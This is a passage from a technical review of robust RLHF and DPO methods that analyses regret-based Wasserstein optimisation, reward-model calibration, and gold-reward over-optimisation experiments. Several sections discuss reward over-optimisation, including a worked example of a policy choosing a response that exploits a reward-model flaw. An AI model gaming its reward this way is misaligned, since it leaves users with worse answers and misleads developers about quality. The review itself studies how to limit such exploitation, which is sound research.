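where z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged, so reversing every label would leave the uncertainty exactly as it was. The estimate is large for responses with unfamiliar features, but it can't detect that raters consistently preferred the wrong response.

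### What calibration would require

A reward model's predictions are calibrated if responses given a 70% chance of winning a comparison win 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *RewardUQ* reports average calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench. But a model may predict 50% because people are evenly split or because it has no relevant data, and only the lack of data is a reason for an opponent to lower the reward. The paper therefore also checks upper and lower bounds on each probability, and reports errors below 0.01. A model can pass this check with very wide bounds, since every probability lies between 0 and 1.

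Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They suggest collecting degrees of confidence, possibly from an AI system, and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. Confidence ratings would add information, but ratings from an AI system may share the reward model's errors.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal prediction, which sets the width of prediction ranges from held-out data. Their reward model predicts a range for each rating. With 99 held-out ratings and a 90% target, they find the width setting that each rating needs to fall inside its range, and use the 90th smallest. A new rating then falls inside its range at least 90% of the time, provided that the new and held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that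 their order carries no information. Policy training breaks this condition because it shifts the policy toward responses unlike those in the held-out set. Pan and colleagues give this drift as a reason for needing uncertainty estimates. Their ranges also cover the ratings rather than true quality, so a bias common to all raters would remain.

Calibration for policy training would therefore need new judgements of the tuned policy's responses, repeated as the policy changes. The errors in these judgements would have to be independent of those in the reward models. Developers can check answers to maths problems directly, but Afrin and Shihab found that 80 pairs of answers were too few to certify an informative limit on their ensemble's error. They estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs. For open-ended prompts they had no such check, and the rankings by two outside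 reward models had a correlation of −0.21.

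## Language models tuned to limit worst-case regret

An ensemble lets developers consider the worst case among several reward models, but many developers train only one. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) build an ambiguity set around a single learned reward function. They tune the language model to limit its worst-case regret, which is how far its average reward could fall short of the best policy's under the same reward function. They argue that the more common goal of maximizing worst-case reward makes a model too cautious.

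### A ball around a single reward function

With only one reward model, the baseline prior gives probability 1 to that model's reward function. A KL ball excludes any prior that gives probability to something the baseline rules out, so a ball of any finite radius contains only the baseline, and the opponent has no other prior to choose. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in imitation learning, where a learner often visits states that the expert never visited.

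A Wasserstein ball around the single reward function does contain other priors. If a prompt has n possible responses, a reward function gives the prompt a list of n scores. The training algorithm measures the distance between two lists as the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. The distance from the baseline to another prior is then the average distance from the learned list r̂ to a list drawn from that prior.

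A policy's expected reward depends on a prior only through its average scores s. If the lists are within δ of r̂ on average, their average is also within δ, because averaging cannot increase the distance. Conversely, the opponent can reach any list s within δ of r̂ by putting all its probability there. The ball of priors therefore reduces to a ball of scores:

$$\sum_i |s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta$$

The opponent can add or subtract up to δ points in total across the scores for a prompt. This limit resets for each prompt, so the opponent is much like the adversary in a robust Markov decision process that chooses separately for each state and action.

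### What the opponent does with its budget

Let πᵢ be the probability that the policy gives response i. Under any list of scores, the best policy always gives the response with the highest score. If that is response k, the regret is sₖ minus the policy's average score. Raising sₖ by one point increases the regret by 1 − πₖ. Lowering the score of another response j by one point increases it by πⱼ, which can't be more than 1 − πₖ because the probabilities add up to one. The opponent therefore does best by spending its whole budget on raising one response, and the worst-case regret is

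$$\delta+\max_k\,(\hat r_k-\delta\pi_k)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

An opponent who wants to maximise the policy's regret raises the score of the response with the highest r̂ₖ − δπₖ, which is a high-scoring response that the policy gives too little probability. An opponent who wants to minimise the policy's reward instead subtracts the whole budget δ from the score of the policy's most likely response, so the worst-case reward is the average score minus δ times the largest probability.

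Suppose responses A, B and C score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.5. The table compares three policies:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Average learned reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If the policy always gives A, the opponent raises B to 1.3, for a regret of 0.3. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.21, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The highest possible worst-case reward is 0.65, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. That policy gives A and B equal probability even though A scores higher.

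### The water-filling rule

To find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, let t be the highest value of r̂ₖ − δπₖ. Each response that scores above t needs a probability of at least (r̂ₖ − t)/δ. The policy that meets these minimums with the highest expected score gives every response except the top-scoring one exactly its minimum, and gives the top-scoring one the remaining probability.

Lowering t by a small amount reduces the opponent's maximum by the same amount. It also moves probability away from the top response, which costs

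$$\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i:\,\hat r_i>t}(\hat r_1-\hat r_i)$$

in average reward per unit of t, where r̂₁ is the top score. The designer lowers t until this cost would exceed 1 or there is no probability left to move. Wang and colleagues call this a water-filling rule, with t as the water level.

In the example, nothing happens until t falls below 0.8. The cost is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so t continues to fall until the minimum probabilities of A and B add up to one:

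$$\frac{1.0-t}{0.5}+\frac{0.8-t}{0.5}=1$$

This gives t = 0.65. B gets 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, A gets 0.7, and C gets nothing because its score is below the water level.

The same calculation gives the policy for other budgets:

| Budget | Lowest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

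In this example, under both criteria, the policy starts to include B at a budget of 0.2 and C at 1.4. But maximising worst-case reward always divides the probability equally among the included responses, whereas limiting regret gives more probability to those with higher scores. As the budget grows, the regret policy also approaches equal probabilities.

### When the learned ranking is wrong

Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as that of the worst-case-reward policy. If the scores in the example are exactly right, the regret policy earns 0.94 and the worst-case-reward policy earns 0.90, but a policy that always gives A earns 1.00. Ordinary training is already optimal when the ranking is correct, so the theorem does not explain why either kind of robustness would help.

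If the true scores of A and B are swapped, the regret policy gets a reward of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the worst-case-reward policy and 0.80 for always giving A. The regret policy relies on the learned ranking more than the worst-case-reward policy does, but less than always giving A.

This trust is a weakness when the highest-scoring response exploits a flaw in the reward model. Suppose an exploit scores 10 but is worth nothing, and an honest response scores 2 and is worth 2. With a budget below 8, the policies under both criteria always choose the exploit. With a budget of 10, the regret policy chooses the exploit with probability 0.9, while the worst-case reward policy chooses it with probability 0.5.

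The paper's other theoretical argument concerns how well the reward model's training data cover each response. When a language model is tuned for worst-case reward, the bound on its regret grows with the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of giving a response to that response's share of the data. When it is tuned for worst-case regret, the ratio uses the difference between the best policy's probability and a plausible rival's, so a rarely covered response matters little if both policies give it equally often. But this second bound can be larger than the first if a plausible rival often gives responses that the data hardly cover.

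### Turning the rule into a bonus

A language model can't list every possible response, so Wang and colleagues convert the rule into a training signal. They start from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

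To limit regret, the policy should maximise its average reward minus the highest value of r̂ₖ − δπₖ. The derivative of this objective with respect to πₖ is r̂ₖ, plus δ if k is the response the opponent would raise. Training against the opponent is therefore the same as ordinary training with a bonus of δ for that response.

If the policy in the example always gives A, the bonus goes to B, whose reward rises to 1.3, and the policy starts to give B more often. Once the probabilities reach 0.7 and 0.3, A and B tie for the bonus. An average bonus of 0.15 for A and 0.35 for B brings both rewards to 1.15, so shifting probability between them no longer increases the policy's expected reward. Ensemble methods lower the reward of a disputed response, whereas this method raises the reward of a good response that the policy rarely gives, which makes the policy less likely to concentrate on a single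 response.

The response that the opponent would raise may not be in the sample, so Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth version. This spreads the bonus over all responses:

$$\text{bonus}_k=\delta\,\frac{e^{(\hat r_k-\delta\pi_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau}}$$

A lower temperature τ brings the bonus closer to the exact rule but makes it harder to estimate from a sample. With most other choices of distance between score lists, the bonus would depend on how the policy spreads its probability over responses outside the sample.

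### Where the implementation departs from the theory

| | Theory | Main training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Every possible response to a prompt | 16 sampled responses |
| Probabilities | The policy's own | Each response's share of the group's total |
| Maximum | Exact | Smoothed, with a temperature of 2 |
| Budget | Fixed before the policy is chosen | Grows as the policy changes |
| Policy | Free to differ for every prompt | One network with shared weights |

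The smoothing error can be as large as τ log n. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and responses of 128 tokens, log n is about 1,500, so the bound is about 3,000 points. The learned rewards rose by less than 3 points in the experiments, so the bound is too loose to show how close the smoothed objective is to the exact one.

The use of shares may cause a more serious problem. Let pₖ be a response's share of the total probability of its group of G responses. The published formula for the sampled bonus simplifies to

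$$\frac{\delta\,G\,e^{(\hat r_k-\delta p_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j \frac{1}{p_j}\,e^{(\hat r_j-\delta p_j)/\tau}}$$

where δ is now a budget scaled to the size of the group. If any share is tiny, the denominator is enormous and the bonus nearly disappears for the whole group. Take a group of two responses with equal scores, a budget of 40 and a temperature of 2. With equal shares, each response gets a bonus of 20. If one is a million times as likely as the other, neither bonus reaches 0.0001.

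Such differences arise easily in long responses. If the average token probability is 0.50 in one response and 0.43 in another, the first is over three million times as likely after 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues justify the rescaling by assuming that all the probabilities are similar, and they don't report how large the bonuses were. If their code follows the formula, the method may often have been close to plain GRPO.

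They also tested a hard version, which gives the entire bonus to one sampled response. A bonus of 40 overwhelms ordinary differences in reward. In a group of 16, GRPO rescales the chosen response's reward to about 3.9 and the others to about −0.3, while a one-point difference in reward changes the rescaled value by only 0.1.

### A budget that grows with optimisation

Reward models tend to make larger errors as a policy moves away from the responses on which they were trained. The KL formula from the labour example gives a limit on this growth. If h is the absolute error in the learned reward, then for every λ > 0,

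$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\lambda h}]\Big)$$

The last term depends only on the reference model, so it stays constant during training. In the best-of-n example, one response in 1,000 has an error of 10 and the others have none, so the average error is 0.01. A policy 1 nat from the reference model could have an average error of up to 2.2. A policy 6.9 nats away could give the flawed response every time, for an average error of 10.

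This is why Wang and colleagues let the budget grow with the KL divergence. Their formula adds a multiple of the divergence to a base budget, which a developer would set by comparing the reward model with a stronger one on a few prompts. The training runs omitted the base budget and used 10 times the estimated divergence, smoothed over 20 updates, so the budget started near zero and would reach 40 at a divergence of 4 nats.

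The divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has moved towards errors, so the budget also grows when the policy learns to give better answers. The inequality applies to the average error over the policy's own responses, whereas the budget in the theory is the total error over all possible responses.

Each training step treats the budget as fixed, so it does not penalise the policy for changes that enlarge the set. Accounting for this effect would act much like a KL penalty.

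### Testing the method against a gold reward model

Wang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. A reward model with 184 million parameters supplied the training reward. They used a larger reward model as the gold standard and kept it out of the policy updates.

The gold model did, however, influence training in other ways. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller reward model on 20,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, which raised its agreement with the gold model on held-out pairs from 73.6% to 85.7%. They also used the gold model to choose settings for the regret method. For the version with a smooth bonus and a growing budget, they searched over five multiples of the divergence and four temperatures.

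Each run lasted 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt. No method had a KL penalty. The researchers measured rewards on held-out prompts every five updates, relative to the untuned model, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, with the learned reward and the KL divergence at the same point:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward | KL divergence |
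|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

BSPO penalises responses unlike those in the training data, and InfoRM penalises the amount of information that an auxiliary reward model extracts from a response. If the gold scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a response that scores 1.43 points higher than another should win 81% of comparisons, a lead of 1.27 points should win 78%, and a lead of 0.79 points should win 69%.

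The result for worst-case reward supports the claim that it is too cautious, but the comparison with the best regret method is uneven because the worst-case-reward method had a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues found that the growing budget and the smooth bonus each improved the regret method. Against the hard regret method, the worst-case-reward method lost 1.17 to 0.79.

The lead over GRPO is less convincing because it is small, the researchers searched over many settings for their own method, and the published bonus formula gives some reason to doubt that the bonus had much effect. All the existing methods for limiting over-optimisation did worse than GRPO and PPO, which had no such protection. The ensembles were at a particular disadvantage because their members came from small general-purpose language encoders, while GRPO used a model already trained to predict rewards. The ensembles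 also lacked the small KL penalty that had helped ensembles in earlier work by Coste and colleagues.

The advantage of the regret method depended on the reward model. Over-optimisation was stronger with the original small reward model, which matched the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. With a larger one that matched it on 95.2%, the methods performed similarly. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when the reward model is informative but imperfect.

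### What a gold reward model can show

A gold reward model can show whether a policy tuned on one set of scores also does well on another. Researchers can easily repeat this test at every stage of training to detect over-optimisation, but it doesn't measure whether people would prefer the responses. In this experiment, the small reward model learned from the gold model's labels, so it probably picked up some of the gold model's mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake will score higher with both models.

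Wang and colleagues also cite the gap between the gold and learned rewards as evidence that their method reduces over-optimisation. This gap is hard to interpret because the two reward models may use different scales. Doubling every score from one model would change the gap without changing any ranking.

The peak gold reward measures how good the policy was at its best, but not how much it deteriorated afterwards. A developer who could see only the learned reward would not know when to stop training to get that peak.

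### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model. It relies on the exponential tilting formula for the best policy in RLHF. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

DPO substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels, and training adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices as well as possible.

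Several researchers have added ambiguity sets to DPO. These sets contain distributions of preference data, not priors over reward functions. Future users might make different comparisons from the people in the dataset, so the researchers train the policy to minimise its worst-case prediction loss over the distributions in the set.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) let the prompts, responses and preferences all vary. Their KL version, KLDPO, weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so training concentrates on the comparisons that the policy predicts worst. Their Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty for losses that change quickly when the data change slightly. Both algorithms approximate the worst-case problem.

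Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies, the error in estimating the robust policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They leave open whether a better analysis would give a faster rate.

One test used a GPT-2 model tuned on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched its training, but its performance dropped sharply as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions remained stable. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did better with either robust version than with DPO on five measures of response quality, three of which were not used in training.

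They also tested larger Llama models on standard benchmarks. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with τ = 0.005 for KLDPO:

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The comparison does not include the model before tuning, so DPO's very low mathematics score may mean that tuning damaged the model and that KLDPO did less damage. The setting of τ = 0.005 is also extreme, because it gives a preference pair about 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower.

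### A smaller set for uncertain preferences

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, agree that standard DRO is too cautious, but they shrink the set of distributions it guards against instead of switching to regret. They argue that an opponent who can change the whole data distribution may concentrate on prompts and responses that rarely occur. Developers largely control how they collect prompts and responses, but people's preferences remain noisy however much data developers collect. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the opponent change only the preferences.

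Suppose people prefer one response to another with probability q. The opponent may change this to any p within a chi-squared ball:

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

In the worst case, p shifts as far as allowed against the policy's own prediction. With ρ = 0.1, a preference of 0.90 can fall to 0.81, or one of 0.60 to 0.45. This shift has a simple formula, so the method adds almost no computation. The method is equivalent to penalising the policy for making confident predictions when people's preferences are uncertain.

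If the opponent can move a preference to 0.5, the best prediction for that pair is a tie, as Grünwald and Dawid's maximum-entropy result implies. With ρ = 0.1, this applies to every preference between 0.35 and 0.65. The opponent can't change a preference of 0 or 1, so a dataset with one yes-or-no label per pair gets no protection unless the developer first replaces the labels with less certain ones.

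Kim and colleagues tuned a small Phi-3 model on preference probabilities from a reward model, after mixing in reversed preferences. They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier method that uses a KL set over the whole data distribution. The table shows how often the reward model scored the tuned model's response above the preferred response in the dataset:

| Method | No reversal | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
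|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues state that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on measures based on the reward model, but both DPO and DrDPO do better at 30% noise. That result also counts against the argument that a set over the whole distribution is too cautious. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, DrDPO was best at 0% and 30% noise, and DPO-PRO led only at 60%.

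At 60%, the mixed preferences all lie between 40% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats them all as ties, so its ideal policy is the reference model. It outperforms DPO there because it learns almost nothing from preferences that mostly point the wrong way.

A second test used data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs a mobile health programme for mothers in India. A Llama model wrote reward functions for allocating a limited number of calls from health workers among the mothers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting policies. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the policies from the training data, DrDPO won 40.0% and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the preferences reversed, DPO's win rate fell to 45.0%, while DrDPO's rose to 54.8% and DPO-PRO's to 63.9%. Robustness could explain a smaller decline than DPO's, but not why DrDPO and DPO-PRO improved when the preferences were noisier.
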